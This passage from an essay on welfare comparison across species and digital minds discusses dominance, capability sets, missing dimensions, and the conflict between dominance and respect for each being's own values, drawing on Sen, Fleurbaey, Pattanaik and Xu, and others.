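We can extend the intersection approach from single lives to sets of lives by treating each admissible set of weights as a possible preference. Suppose the best life another neighbour, Farid, can achieve is (5, 5, 3), and his other options have lower scores. Neither of Ben's options dominates (5, 5, 3). But if nourishment has more weight than moving about, Ben's stay-at-home life ranks above it, and otherwise his taxi life does. Ben's set therefore ranks above Farid's under all positive weights. So we can sometimes rank two sets even when we can't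 rank the individual lives in them.

Sen proposed a stricter comparison that considers more than the best life in each set. One set ranks at least as high as another if we can pair each option in the second with its own option in the first that is at least as good. According to Foster, when there are five options with no ties, this rule leaves about 15 per cent of comparisons unranked, compared with 61 per cent under inclusion. It leaves fewer unranked because it requires ranking the five options first.

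### Applying the rules to very different minds

These rules were designed for people, so using them for other minds is an extension. A bat can find moths by echolocation and a human can read a novel, so each set contains lives that are missing from the other. Set inclusion therefore can't rank the two sets, however well or badly either is doing, because even a bat in a cramped cage can live in ways that a thriving human can't.

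Ranking sets by the number of options they contain gives strange results. Suppose a digital mind can do nothing except look at a screen filled with one of the 16,777,216 colours an ordinary display can produce. If each colour counts as an option, this mind has far more options than a person choosing among a hundred careers. We could reverse the result by dividing the person's options more finely, such as by counting every possible time for lunch as a separate life. But we have no basis for deciding how finely to divide one being's options relative to the other's.

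Comparing sets by volume works worse. If a being can't function at all on some dimension, its set has no extent in that direction, so its volume is zero. Humans lack a bat's sonar and bats can't read, so every human set and every bat set has zero volume. All humans and bats would therefore tie, including a starving human and a thriving one.

A diversity rule would discount the 16,777,216 colours if they were near-duplicates. They are near-duplicates to us, but another mind might find two shades as different as we find two careers. A bat may recognise two different insects from echoes that sound the same to a person. We could measure how different a being's options are by its own perception, but we would then need a way to convert a bat's scale of difference into a human one.

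Elementary evaluation judges each set by its best life, so we would still have to rank the best human life against the best bat life, which is the problem we started with. Allowing many possible weights doesn't solve it. The human's best life ranks first if reading has enough weight, and the bat's does if echolocation has enough, so the sets stay unranked unless we can justify a narrower range of weights.

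One possible improvement is to use each being's own values to judge how much its options are worth. Pattanaik and Xu (2024) prove that an evaluator who makes even moderate allowance for differences in people's values can't also satisfy some compelling criteria for comparing their freedom, including a dominance requirement. They extend this impossibility result to well-being that depends on both the life a person achieves and the freedom to choose it. They also show that weaker criteria still allow some comparisons between people who are very well off and people who are very badly off.

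## What happens to dominance when two minds share few dimensions?

Even when two beings share every dimension, dominance ranks few pairs of lives when there are many dimensions. The earlier formula for unrelated scores, 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, treats each of the n dimensions as a coin toss, and one life dominates the other only if it wins every toss.

Engineers face the same difficulty when they design something to meet several goals, such as a drug that should be potent, cheap and free of side effects. In *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021) derived the same formula and ran tests on randomly generated problems, each with 1,024 possible solutions. With two goals, fewer than 5 per cent of the solutions were undominated. The share rose to about half with seven goals and to more than 99 per cent with twenty.

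Dominance can rank many more pairs if scores tend to rise and fall together. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and every two dimensions have a correlation of 0.5. One life's lead over the other on each dimension then behaves like a random number specific to that dimension minus a random number shared by all n dimensions. The life is ahead on every dimension if the shared number is the smallest of the n + 1 numbers, and the chance of that is 1/(n + 1). Either life could be the one ahead, so the chance that one dominates the other is 2/(n + 1).

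| Dimensions | Chance that one life dominates, unrelated scores | Same, with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 6% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 18% |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 10% |

Negative correlation between abilities makes dominance rarer. *Pareto Local Optima of Multiobjective NK-Landscapes with Correlated Objectives* (2012) counts the options in simulated two-goal problems that no slightly different option dominates. The average was 82,093 when the correlation between the goals was −0.9, and 672 when it was 0.9. We can't assume that abilities are positively correlated across species, even if they tend to be among people, because an animal that puts energy into one ability may have less for others. Some cave fish, for example, have lost their sight but have sharper non-visual senses than their relatives at the surface.

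Rough scoring also lets dominance rank more pairs, because one life can dominate another despite ties on some dimensions. *From Composite Indicators to Partial Orders* (Fattore, Maggino and Colombo, 2012) describes deprivation in Italy using three survey questions: whether a household struggles to make ends meet, and how often in the past year it received donations of food and of money. The first question has two possible answers and the others have four each, which makes 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 possible sets of answers and 496 pairs of sets. Dominance ranks 268 of these pairs, or 54 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for three unrelated dimensions without ties. Some of the extra rankings may be wrong, though, because two households that both answer "sometimes" may not have needed help equally often, and a finer scale might show that neither dominates the other.

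All of this assumes that both beings can function on every dimension. If one of them can't function on some dimension, we could assign it a score there anyway, leave that dimension out of the comparison, or decline to rank the pair.

### Filling the blank with a score

The obvious score for something a being can't do is zero. Suppose we score Anna's life and the life of a bat in a cramped cage on nourishment, company, reading and echolocation. Anna's life is (7, 6, 8, 0) and the bat's is (1, 1, 0, 2). Anna is far ahead on the two dimensions they share, but the bat is ahead on echolocation, so her life doesn't dominate the bat's. Raising her other scores to 10 would make no difference. If each being scores above zero on a dimension the other lacks, neither can dominate the other.

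*Skyline Query Processing for Incomplete Data* (Khalefa, Mokbel and Levandoski, 2008) describes the same effect in databases of things like hotels and films. It compares two items with the scores (5, 2, –, 2) and (3, –, 5, 1), where a dash marks a missing entry. The first item is ahead on both dimensions where the two items each have a score. But if we fill each blank with the lowest possible value, the second item is ahead on the third dimension, so the first no longer dominates.

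Scoring a missing dimension as zero allows some rankings when only one being has an exclusive dimension, but it favours that being. Suppose a digital mind could do everything that matters to a hen and could also enjoy chess. Its life would dominate the hen's if it enjoyed some chess and did at least as well on everything else. But the hen's life could never dominate as long as the digital mind enjoyed a little chess, however miserable it was otherwise. Anyone listing the dimensions could therefore protect a being from ranking below another by adding something only that being can do. This probably favours humans, since they write the lists and find it easier to notice what hens can't do than what only hens can.

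A bat's inability to read also probably isn't a shortfall. An adult human who can't read lacks something important in most societies, but a bat has no use for reading. Nussbaum's proposal to use a separate list of capabilities for each kind of animal would avoid giving the bat a zero for reading.

The opposite approach is to assume that nothing is missing. The United Nations Development Programme's global poverty index includes nutrition, but some households have no member whose nutrition the survey can measure, and UNDP (2025) assumes that these households are not deprived in it. If we did the same for species, the bat would get 10 for reading and Anna would get 10 for echolocation. Unless Anna had a perfect reading score herself, she would be behind the bat on reading, which is absurd, and her life could not dominate the bat's.

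The household's blank also differs in kind from the bat's. Everyone in the household eats, so there is a fact about how well nourished they are that the survey failed to record, but there is no fact about how well a bat reads. It can be hard to tell which kind of blank we have. If we don't know whether company matters to an octopus, we may be missing a score, or its life may have no such dimension.

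### Comparing only on shared dimensions

If we ignore reading and echolocation, Anna's life dominates the caged bat's by (7, 6) to (1, 1), which seems right. But a well-kept bat's life, scored (8, 7), would dominate Anna's, and everything she gets from reading would not count.

The method can give contradictory results when it compares three kinds of being. Suppose A can have company and play, B can play and roam, and C can roam and have company. Each pair shares exactly one dimension.

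| Being | Company | Play | Roaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | – |
| B | – | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | – | 1 |

A ranks above B on play, B ranks above C on roaming, and C ranks above A on company. Someone who wanted to help the worse off of any two beings would help B over A, C over B, and A over C, so they could never settle on which of the three to help.

Khalefa and colleagues show that such cycles can also arise with film ratings, since hardly anyone rates every film. A cycle is a more serious fault than incompleteness. We may be able to fill a gap in a ranking later, but a cycle violates Suzumura's consistency condition, so no complete ordering can preserve all three rankings. Cycles can arise only when we combine comparisons that rest on different dimensions. Beings with the same blanks, such as two bats or two people, all have the same dimensions, so ordinary dominance applies and we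 can compare them safely.

We could prevent cycles by using only the dimensions that every being in the comparison shares, but then the ranking of two beings can depend on a third. Suppose a person scores 6 for nourishment and 4 for company, while a hen scores 5 for each. Neither life dominates the other. If we add a digital mind that needs no food but can have company, company becomes the only dimension all three share, and the hen now ranks above the person even though neither of their lives has changed.

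Requiring a lead on only most of the dimensions doesn't help, because the resulting ranking can be circular. Suppose three beings score (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2). The first leads the second on two of the three dimensions, the second leads the third on two, and the third leads the first on two. *K-Dominant Skyline Join Queries* (2017) describes a general rule of this type, in which one item dominates another if it is at least as good on a chosen number of dimensions and strictly better on at least one. If that number is half of the dimensions or fewer, two items can dominate each other.

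The remaining option is to leave a pair unranked whenever one being has a dimension that the other lacks. This can't create a cycle, because it only ranks beings with the same dimensions. However, it would leave a thriving bat unranked against a person in such constant agony that she can't read, talk or enjoy anyone's company. They would be unranked because humans in general can do things that bats can't, even though this person can't do them either.

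### Describing dimensions more broadly

Whether a dimension is exclusive depends partly on how we describe it. Only the bat can echolocate, but both the bat and Anna can find their way around. Sen noted in his Cambridge lectures that we can go on subdividing a person's doings and beings indefinitely, so choosing which ones to list is already a judgement about what matters.

In *Poor, Relatively Speaking* (1983), Sen used a broad description of this kind to resolve a dispute about poverty. The sociologist Peter Townsend had argued that no needs are absolute, because the necessities of life change with society. Sen replied that poverty is absolute in terms of capabilities, even though it is often relative in terms of goods. He cited Adam Smith's observation that the ancient Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, while a labourer in Smith's Europe would be ashamed to appear in public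 without a linen shirt. The labourer needs the shirt to avoid shame altogether, not merely to be less ashamed than other people.

In a more modern example, Sen said that a British schoolchild might need a television to keep up with lessons, while a schoolchild in Tanzania would not. Both children have the same need for an education, but meeting it takes more goods in Britain. Sen thought the goods required vary fairly little for some capabilities, such as being well nourished, and enormously for others, such as having self-respect or taking part in the life of a community.

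Applying this to a bat takes Sen's idea further than he did. A shirt is a possession that serves a functioning Sen assumed to be the same for everyone, whereas echolocation is something the bat does. We can treat echolocation as a mere means, like the shirt, only if what matters to the bat is finding moths and avoiding walls, however it does so. That is plausible, though we can't rule out that the bat enjoys echolocating. The same assumption is less plausible for reading, because a summary of a novel would tell Anna what happens, but she would miss most of what makes reading it worthwhile.

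A broad description such as "company" picks out a real common dimension only if there is an answer to which of two beings has more of it. Dominance doesn't require exact units. We could square everyone's scores for company without changing any dominance ranking, because squaring positive numbers preserves their order. But we must apply the same change to both beings' scores. Suppose a person scores 6 for company on a scale designed for people, and a hen scores 5 on a scale designed for hens. If we stretch the hen scale so that 5 becomes 7, comparisons between hens stay the same, but the hen now scores higher than the person. Company is therefore a shared dimension only if something ties the two scales together.

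Nourishment passes this test better than most dimensions. Different bodies need different amounts of food, even among humans. In *Poor, Relatively Speaking*, Sen noted that people in the Indian state of Kerala had the country's lowest average calorie intake and its highest longevity. He attributed this partly to fairer food distribution and better medical services, and partly to Keralites needing fewer calories than, say, the larger Punjabis. We can allow for such differences by measuring whether a body gets what it needs to stay alive and healthy. By that measure, it seems reasonable to call a starving hen worse nourished than a well-fed person.

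Company is harder to compare. A hen may live with thirty other hens, while a person may have three close friends. Counting companions would give the hen ten times as much company, but it would miss what is good about friendship. We could instead measure how much each suffers when isolated, provided we can compare the suffering of a hen and a person.

"Control over surroundings" is the most doubtful of the three. A thermostat controls room temperature more reliably than most people do, but we don't conclude from this that its life is going well. Control presumably matters because it lets a being get what it wants or avoid what distresses it. If we ignored that reason, a computer system running a power station would score very highly even if nothing mattered to it.

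Broad descriptions can also hide a choice of weights. Suppose we merge sight and echolocation into "perception". Anna scores 8 for sight and 0 for echolocation, while the bat scores 3 and 9. We can't say which of them perceives more without deciding how much sight counts relative to echolocation, so merging the two only moves the weights inside the dimension. If we kept merging until the only dimension left was "living well", we could rank every pair, but we would have settled the entire comparison in the scoring. We can avoid hidden weights by scoring a result that both beings achieve, such as how reliably they find food, but this ignores whatever else their senses do for them.

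Some evidence suggests that a broad description can work across human societies. Silva-Leander defined autonomy as self-rule, hoping to reconcile Townsend's relative view of poverty with Sen's absolute one, and tested the idea on data from the Philippines, Chile and the United Kingdom. Poor people experienced remarkably similar levels of autonomy in all three countries, regardless of their incomes or the functionings they achieved. We would expect this if poverty involved the same lack of autonomy everywhere. But if the data rely on people's own reports, we might see the same pattern because people judge their autonomy by local expectations. We can't ask other species these questions.

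### When more is better for one being and worse for another

Dominance also requires that more of a dimension is never worse. Sen's footnote on this problem covers some easier cases. If something is always bad, such as pain, we can reverse the scale and count a reduction as an improvement. If something is good for some beings and makes no difference to others, he thought the condition for dominance would need adapting. One natural way is to weaken the conclusion. If Anna and a bat were level on everything except reading, we could say that Anna's life is at least as good as the bat's, but not that it is better, because reading may add nothing to the comparison.

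Neither solution works for what Sen called "mixed" objects, such as company, which suits a sheep but not a tiger. Suppose the sheep scores 7 for company, the tiger scores 1, and they score the same on everything else. The sheep's life dominates if more company counts as better, and the tiger's dominates if we reverse the scale, yet each animal may have the amount of company that suits it. Sen accepted that such objects would seriously undermine the plan of listing what has value first and deciding how much it counts later. Comim points out that some measures of political institutions, such as whether a country uses proportional or majoritarian representation, also have no clear better direction for ranking development.

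Sen expected most mixed objects to be means, so his remedy was to go "deeper", to the ends they serve. For example, other tigers may be bad for a tiger only because they compete for prey and sometimes attack. If so, we can drop company from the tiger's list and score how well fed and safe it is.

This doesn't help if company is good for a sheep in itself and solitude is good for a tiger in itself. We could replace company with "having as much company as suits you" and count how far each animal is from its ideal. If the ideal is 7 for the sheep and 1 for the tiger, a sheep with 7 and a tiger with 1 would tie. But a sheep with 5 and a tiger with 3 would also tie, since each is two units from its ideal. That assumes a slightly lonely sheep is exactly as badly off as a slightly crowded tiger, so the common dimension would again depend on a comparison between two separate scales.

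### Where dominance still gives a ranking

Dominance is most useful for comparing beings of the same kind, or two periods in one being's life. If a farmer gives a hen somewhere to dust-bathe and nothing else in its life gets worse, the hen's new life dominates its old one. We don't need to know how much dust-bathing matters relative to food, or how a hen compares with anything else.

Dominance can still rank extreme cases across kinds if we use zero scores. For Anna's life to dominate a bat's, the bat must score zero on everything that only bats can do, and Anna must do at least as well on everything else. A bat that had lost its hearing and could no longer fly might meet this condition if it was also hungry and alone. Similarly, a thriving bat's life could dominate that of the person in agony if she scores zero on every exclusively human dimension. These rankings depend on the list of functionings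 being complete. Adding a single missing functioning that the bat in poor health still has would overturn the first ranking.

The condition is stricter for capability sets. A healthy sleeping bat isn't echolocating but still could, whereas the bat that has lost its hearing no longer can.

We can also compare two beings on one dimension at a time. Sen argued that if someone's nourishment improved while their housing got worse, this would be worth knowing even if we couldn't say whether their life had improved overall. A hen on a failing farm may be much worse nourished than the farmer, which is a reason to feed it whether or not we can rank their lives.

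Dominance can rank policies that affect many kinds of being, provided we compare each being's life under one policy only with its own life under the other. Suppose a government that divides a river between farms and a wetland finds a way to irrigate the same fields with less water. It can send the water it saves to the wetland, so that the birds have more food and the farmers lose nothing. If no being's life gets worse on any dimension and some lives get better, the new policy is an improvement.

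## Can dominance be combined with respect for each being's own values?

Dominance compares two lives without any information about which dimensions matter most to the beings who live them. Although it imposes nobody's weights on anyone else, it conflicts with even a modest respect for each being's own values. Economists and philosophers discovered this conflict while working on a problem in John Rawls's theory of justice.

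### Rawls's index and Arneson's dilemma

Rawls judged how well off people are by their "primary goods", which he thought people need for almost any plan of life. They include liberties, positions of authority, income and wealth. Because there are several goods, he needed an index to combine them. *Social choice and the indexing dilemma* (Fleurbaey, 2006) traces the dispute over how to build one.

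Rawls hoped to need weights for primary goods only when assessing the least advantaged group. Better-off people often have more of every primary good that is unequally distributed, so dominance would be enough to identify them as better off. For the least advantaged, he would ask which combination of goods it would be rational for a representative member to prefer.

The economist Kenneth Arrow objected in 1973 that weighing several goods against one another is "in principle as difficult as the problem of interpersonal comparability with which we started". Another economist, Serge-Christophe Kolm, suggested using preferences over personal characteristics as well as goods, which amounts to asking which person one would rather be. Rawls rejected this because he thought people's ideas of a good life were opposed and incommensurable. He replied that the index of goods was "a moral and practical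 problem", not a psychological measurement. On this view, fairness should determine the weights, but Rawls didn't explain how.

In 1990 the philosopher Richard Arneson posed this difficulty as a dilemma. If the same weights apply to everyone, people with unusual priorities can complain that society is judging their lives by someone else's idea of the good, which philosophers call perfectionism. If the weights instead follow each person's own priorities, the index seems to become a measure of welfare, which Rawls wanted to avoid. The complaint about common weights is stronger across species, because people choosing the weights would probably give dust-bathing very little, although hens may care about it a great deal.

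Dominance needs no weights, so it avoids the dilemma when we compare two possible lives for the same being. But problems arise when we compare the lives of beings with different values.

### How the cycle arises

Suppose a shelter houses a dog and a cat. Only company and roaming matter to them, and we can score both animals on the same scales. The dog would give up three units of roaming for one of company, while the cat would give up three units of company for one of roaming. We can describe the dog's values by the total 3c + r and the cat's by c + 3r, where c is company and r is roaming. Each total ranks different lives for one animal, but we can't compare the dog's total with the cat's.

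| Ranking | Reason |
|---|---|
| The dog with (9, 1) is better off than the dog with (3, 11) | The dog's own values: 28 against 20 |
| The dog with (3, 11) is better off than the cat with (2, 10) | Dominance |
| The cat with (2, 10) is better off than the cat with (10, 2) | The cat's own values: 32 against 16 |
| The cat with (10, 2) is better off than the dog with (9, 1) | Dominance |

If we follow the rankings from top to bottom, the dog with (9, 1) is better off than itself. Unlike the cycle between beings that could have company, play or roam, this one doesn't depend on missing dimensions, since both animals can have company and roam. Neither dominance nor the animals' own values would produce a cycle here alone, but together they do. Leaving some other pairs unranked doesn't remove the cycle, because these two principles require all four rankings.

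The conflict also affects decisions about who should get what. Fleurbaey notes that the philosopher Allan Gibbard and others had already derived this conflict from a principle about transfers. Under this principle, if one being has more of everything than another, moving some from the first to the second is an improvement, as long as the first still has more of everything afterwards. We can apply this to the shelter, again listing company first.

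| Stage | Cat's life | Dog's life |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (14, 5) | (10, 1) |
| After moving one unit of each from cat to dog | (13, 4) | (11, 2) |
| After a change that both animals find neutral | (1, 8) | (8, 11) |
| After moving one unit of each from dog to cat | (2, 9) | (7, 10) |

Both transfers count as improvements, and the change between them leaves each animal equally well off by its own values. The situation at the end should therefore be better than the one at the start. But the cat's total is 29 and the dog's is 31 in both situations, so neither has gained anything by its own values.

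### The theorem and its conditions

We might suspect that the example works only because the dog and the cat have such different priorities. Pattanaik and Xu (2007), in *Minimal relativism, dominance, and standard of living comparisons based on functionings*, showed that the conflict is much more general. Their theorem concerns four conditions on how we compare lives:

1. **Weak dominance.** A life with more on at least one dimension and no less on any is at least as good, whichever beings live the two lives.
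2. **Minimal relativism.** For at least two lives, x and y, there are two beings such that x is better for one of them and y is better for the other.
3. **Transitivity.** If one life is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, the first is at least as good as the third.
4. **Continuity.** If x is better than y for some being, x remains better when we make x slightly worse and y slightly better.

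No comparison can satisfy all four. In *Liberal Resourcism*, Tungodden and Vallentyne give a short proof of a closely related result, which we can illustrate with the two animals. Suppose x is better for the dog and y is better for the cat. By continuity, we can make y slightly worse and x slightly better on every dimension, and the cat will still be better off with the reduced y than with the improved x. By dominance, the dog with y is at least as well off as the cat with the reduced y, and the cat with the improved x is at least as well off as the dog with x. The dog is therefore better off with y than with x, which contradicts the assumption that x is better for the dog. In the shelter example, x is (9, 1), y is (3, 11) and each change is one unit.

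Pattanaik and Xu also apply minimal relativism to differences between communities' norms, so the difference doesn't have to come from what the beings want. Basing the weights on what makes a dog's life go well, instead of on what the dog prefers, therefore avoids the conflict only if such weights rank lives in the same order for dogs and cats.

*On Dominance and Context-dependence in Multi-attribute Decisions* (Pattanaik and Xu, 2008) describes an example of the same structure outside welfare, by the philosopher Caspar Hare. A man choosing a car always prefers one that is better in both comfort and style. When the two qualities conflict, he gives more weight to comfort if the cars are Mercedes and to style if they are Bentleys. His preferences can't be both transitive and continuous. Someone who relied on dominance whenever it applied, but used different weights for dogs and cats, would have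 the same problem.

The intersection approach doesn't resolve the conflict either. Brun and Tungodden showed in *Non-welfaristic theories of justice* (2004) that it is incompatible with the Pareto principle unless everyone has identical preferences. As long as all the weights are positive, the approach includes every dominance ranking, so the cycle remains however narrow the range of weights. We could avoid the cycle by also applying a wide range of weights to the dog's own possible lives, so that (9, 1) and (3, 11) stay unranked. But then we couldn't say which is better for the dog, even if it chose the same one every time.

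Sen had suggested that the more people agree in their rankings, the easier it would be to agree on an index. Fleurbaey proved that partial agreement, such as agreeing that more of everything is better, isn't enough. If we apply dominance across beings to a range of lives and also respect each being's own values, every being must rank all the lives in that range in the same order, leaving aside ranges made up of a few scattered points.

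He reached the same result for sets of options. If each capability set in the shelter contains one of the lives in the cycle and all lives with lower scores, that life is the best in its set, so comparing the sets produces the same cycle. Fleurbaey accepts that a badly composed set is less harmful than a badly composed life, because the being still has a choice. But he sees no reason to deny individuals a say in what their set contains.

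### Does more of everything always mean a better life?

Tungodden and Vallentyne also criticise dominance directly. They imagine one person with 100 oranges and 1 apple, and another with 99 oranges and no apples. The first cares almost entirely about apples, and the second almost entirely about oranges. Dominance implies that the first is better off, even though she has very little of what she wants and the second has plenty.

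This weakens the earlier judgement that Anna's life is better than Ben's however anyone weighs food against friends. Either of them would presumably prefer her life to any of his options, but that only shows how one person would rank the two lives. If Anna cared almost only about company and Ben almost only about getting around, her 6 for company might not leave her better off than his 8 for getting around leaves him.

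If a person has much more nourishment, safety and company than a hen, and leads by as much on the rest of a long list of functionings, it seems right to judge the person better off even if the hen places slightly more weight on nourishment. But this supports dominance only for large leads between beings with similar priorities, and the general principle also applies when one basket of fruit has a single apple more than another.

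### Comparing lives along a reference path

Fleurbaey would give up most cross-being dominance and keep each being's own values. His approach comes from an analysis of Arneson's dilemma that considers three requirements for an index:

- If a being finds two lives equally good, they count as equally good for that being.
- Only the order in which a being ranks lives matters, not any number for how satisfied it is.
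- How well off a being is depends only on its satisfaction with the life it has, not on its ranking of other lives.

Fleurbaey proved that an index meeting all three requirements would have to treat every being as equally well off in every life, apart from lives that score zero on everything. We therefore have to drop at least one. Dropping the first lets us impose common weights, and dropping the second lets us compare levels of satisfaction. These options are the two sides of Arneson's dilemma. Dropping the third gives what Fleurbaey calls the fairness approach. The economist John Roemer had predicted that such an option existed but had not shown how it would work.

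Fleurbaey argues that the third requirement isn't compelling. Suppose one person would prefer an equal share of society's resources to what she has, while another prefers what he has to an equal share. This gives us some reason to think she has been treated less well than he has. We can reach that judgement only by considering how each person ranks a life neither of them has.

One version uses a path of reference lives, such as (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and so on. A being's score is the point on the path that it considers exactly as good as its own life. The dog finds (9, 1) as good as (7, 7), since both total 28 by its values, so its score is 7. The table gives the matching points for all four lives in the cycle, according to each animal's values.

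| Life | Matching point by the dog's values | Matching point by the cat's values |
|---|---|---|
| Dog with (9, 1) | 7 | 3 |
| Dog with (3, 11) | 5 | 9 |
| Cat with (2, 10) | 4 | 8 |
| Cat with (10, 2) | 8 | 4 |

Scoring each life by the animal's own values gives the dog's lives 7 and 5, and the cat's lives 8 and 4. This removes the cycle and preserves each animal's ranking of its own lives, but it reverses both dominance rankings. For example, the dog with (3, 11) now ranks below the cat with (2, 10), even though the dog has more of everything.

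Dominance still holds along the path, where any being with (6, 6) ranks above any being with (5, 5). Fleurbaey calls a set of lives "thin" if, for any two, one has at least as much of everything as the other. He proved that if beings' preferences may take any ordinary form and we respect them all, dominance can apply across beings only within a thin set.

The choice of path can determine who ranks higher. On a path of (1, 3), (2, 6), (3, 9) and so on, the dog with (9, 1) scores about 4.7 and the cat with (2, 10) scores 3.2, so the dog is now better off. The new path contains more of what the cat likes, so the cat reaches a point as good as its own life sooner. Equivalent income uses money similarly and also requires a choice of reference.

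Tungodden and Vallentyne doubt that anyone can justify a single reference for everyone. They propose a neutrality principle for beings whose values differ only in which dimension plays which role. The dog's values become the cat's if we swap company and roaming, so the dog with (9, 1) and the cat with (1, 9) should be equally well off. The path through (1, 1) gives both a score of 7, but the path through (1, 3) gives them unequal scores. They argue that no single path can satisfy the principle for every such group of beings.

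Their own solution is to compare beings only when the beings' values match in this way. This is consistent with respecting each being's preferences, but they acknowledge that it leaves most pairs unranked, so it would be of little use for comparing very different minds. They note that leisure, which has an upper limit, can't play the same role in someone's values as income, which has none. Sleep and computer memory would fail to match for the same reason.

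A reference path also has to contain lives that every being can rank against its own. A bat couldn't rank its life against lives with more and more reading. We could build the path from food and company alone, but this would work only if every human life were exactly as good as a life with some amount of the two. If a person wouldn't give up reading for any amount of food and company, no life on the path would be exactly as good as theirs.

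### Requiring a consensus

To keep dominance across beings, we have to limit how much their individual values count. Sakamoto (2018), in *Equity Criteria Based on the Dominance Principle and Individual Preferences*, contrasts this option with compound indices such as the United Nations' Human Development Index, which apply the same weights to everyone. He compares two lives, (4, 1, 0.8) and (2.5, 2, 1), scored on food spending, education spending and health. With equal weights, the first ranks higher, by 5.8 to 5.5. But if everyone cared much more about education and health than about food, they would all prefer the second.

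The consensus approach rules out such results because it ranks anyone living one life above anyone living another if every individual prefers the first life. One of Sakamoto's methods gives each life the lowest matching point that anyone's values would assign to it. In the shelter, the dog's (9, 1) scores 3 and its (3, 11) scores 5, while the cat's two lives both score 4. Both dominance rankings now hold. However, the method reverses the dog's own preference for (9, 1) over (3, 11) and turns the cat's preference for (2, 10) over (10, 2) into a tie.

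Consensus will also be rarer in a more varied population. Suppose we add a digital mind that can have company and roam, but cares about almost nothing except roaming. It would place the cat's (10, 2) at about 2 on the reference path, while the lowest score for (2, 10) would remain 4. This would break the tie between the cat's two lives in the direction the cat prefers, but only because of the new mind's values. Sakamoto himself notes that individuals with bizarre preferences could greatly distort methods of this kind.

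Another problem appears if the ranking must also favour any change that every individual prefers. Sakamoto proved that a ranking that keeps dominance must then copy one individual's preferences, given continuity and a condition that lets us ignore individuals whose situation doesn't change. If that individual is the cat, the dog's (3, 11) ranks above its (9, 1), no matter how much the dog values company.

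He suggests choosing an individual in the middle of the population, by a measure based on their preferences, so that a few unusual individuals have little influence. That may be reasonable among people with broadly similar lives. But in a population of many species, the middle individual could belong to whichever species is most numerous. Because software is easy to copy, a developer might change whose values decide the ranking by making more copies of one digital mind.

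### Giving up continuity

Continuity fails when one dimension has absolute priority, so that the slightest gain in health outweighs any loss of money. Tungodden and Vallentyne consider such priorities implausible, since a large enough gain in money should be able to offset a tiny loss of health. Their objection is a reason to keep continuity, even though it may seem the easiest condition to abandon.

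Without continuity, we can satisfy Pattanaik and Xu's other three conditions, but in a way that gives very little weight to anyone's values. For example, we could rank lives by adding company and roaming, and use each animal's favourite dimension only to break exact ties. The dog would then rank (6, 4) above (4, 6), and the cat would do the opposite. But (3, 11) would rank above (9, 1) even for the dog, despite its strong preference for company, because the sums are 14 and 10.

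The four rankings in the cycle between the dog and the cat follow from dominance and the animals' own values, without continuity. Dropping continuity therefore doesn't avoid the cycle if we want to respect all of the dog's and the cat's preferences. Pattanaik and Xu used continuity to derive a cycle from the much weaker assumption that two beings rank a single pair of lives differently.

Tungodden and Vallentyne also prove a conflict without assuming continuity. They instead strengthen dominance slightly, so that any two beings with identical scores must be equally well off. Suppose x is better than y for the dog, and y is better than x for the cat. Then the dog with x is better off than the dog with y, who is as well off as the cat with y. The cat with y is better off than the cat with x, who is as well off as the dog with x. The dog with x would therefore have to be better off than itself,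 which is impossible.

### Do very different minds make the conflict worse?

When beings share the same dimensions, greater differences in their values make the conflict harder to dismiss. Suppose each animal gives its favourite dimension k times as much weight as the other dimension. The dog has two possible lives, one with 10 more units of company and the other with 10 more units of roaming. To build the cycle, we give the cat two possible lives, one slightly worse than the dog's roaming life and one slightly better than the dog's company life. Let e be the size of these differences on each dimension.

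Before the changes, the cat's total is 10(k − 1) higher for the life rich in roaming. The changes reduce that lead by 2e(k + 1). The cycle therefore arises whenever e is less than 5(k − 1)/(k + 1).

| Relative weight of the favourite dimension, k | Leads in the dominance steps must be below |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 4 |

If two beings have nearly the same values, this pair of lives produces a cycle only when one being leads the other by less than a quarter of a unit on each dimension. Such leads may be too small to measure, so we could decline to rank the beings by them without losing much. When k is 9, even a lead of 3.9 units on both dimensions still produces the cycle.

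Across species, though, dominance may not apply often enough for the conflict to arise. The cycle requires one human life that dominates a bat's and one bat's life that dominates a human's. If we score missing dimensions as zero, the two dominated lives would have to be unusual, such as a bat's life without echolocation and a human life without reading.

Pattanaik and Xu's proof assumes that every being can have every combination of scores, so it doesn't automatically cover humans and bats. This limits the conflict only because dominance ranks so few human-bat pairs. If we get more rankings by ignoring reading and echolocation, or by merging them into a broader dimension, humans and bats then share the same dimensions and the cycle can return.

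The conflict is therefore likely to be worst for minds that share most functionings but give them very different weights. A developer might create such a digital mind by copying most of a person's psychology but making the copy care nine times as much about work as about company. Comparing identical copies of that mind would not raise the conflict, since they would all rank lives in the same order.

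Respect for each being's own values is easier to apply to very different minds than dominance is. We can offer a hen a choice between more space and more company without knowing how its company compares with a person's. Dominance across beings requires a shared scale for every dimension, and even with one it ignores what each being cares about. But a choice isn't always good evidence of what makes a being's life better, as with a dog that eats chocolate or a digital mind designed to want fourteen stars. We may then have good reason to overrule what the being wants, but any weights we use instead can bring back the cycle if they differ between beings.

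## Where could the weights come from?

An index that ranks a human against a hen or a digital mind needs weights. Economists who build indices of human well-being have tried many methods of setting them. Decancq and Lugo (2010), in *Weights in multidimensional indices of well-being*, survey eight of these methods and sort them into three classes.

| Class | Method | Source of the weights |
|---|---|---|
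| Data-driven | Frequency | How common each kind of deprivation is |
| Data-driven | Statistical | How scores on different dimensions vary together |
| Data-driven | Most favourable | Whatever gives each individual the highest total |
| Normative | Equal or arbitrary | The researcher's choice |
| Normative | Expert opinion | A panel's judgement |
| Normative | Price-based | Prices, or estimates of what people would pay |
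| Hybrid | Stated preference | What people say matters |
| Hybrid | Hedonic | How well each dimension predicts life satisfaction |

David Hume argued that facts alone can't establish what ought to be, which is a problem for the data-driven methods. A survey can measure how many people own a refrigerator, but not how much owning one matters. Normative methods start from a view about what matters, so they impose it on people who disagree. Decancq and Lugo suggest that hybrid methods may suffer from both problems. Using a range of admissible weights avoids both problems but leaves some pairs of capability sets unranked.

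### Reading the weights off the data

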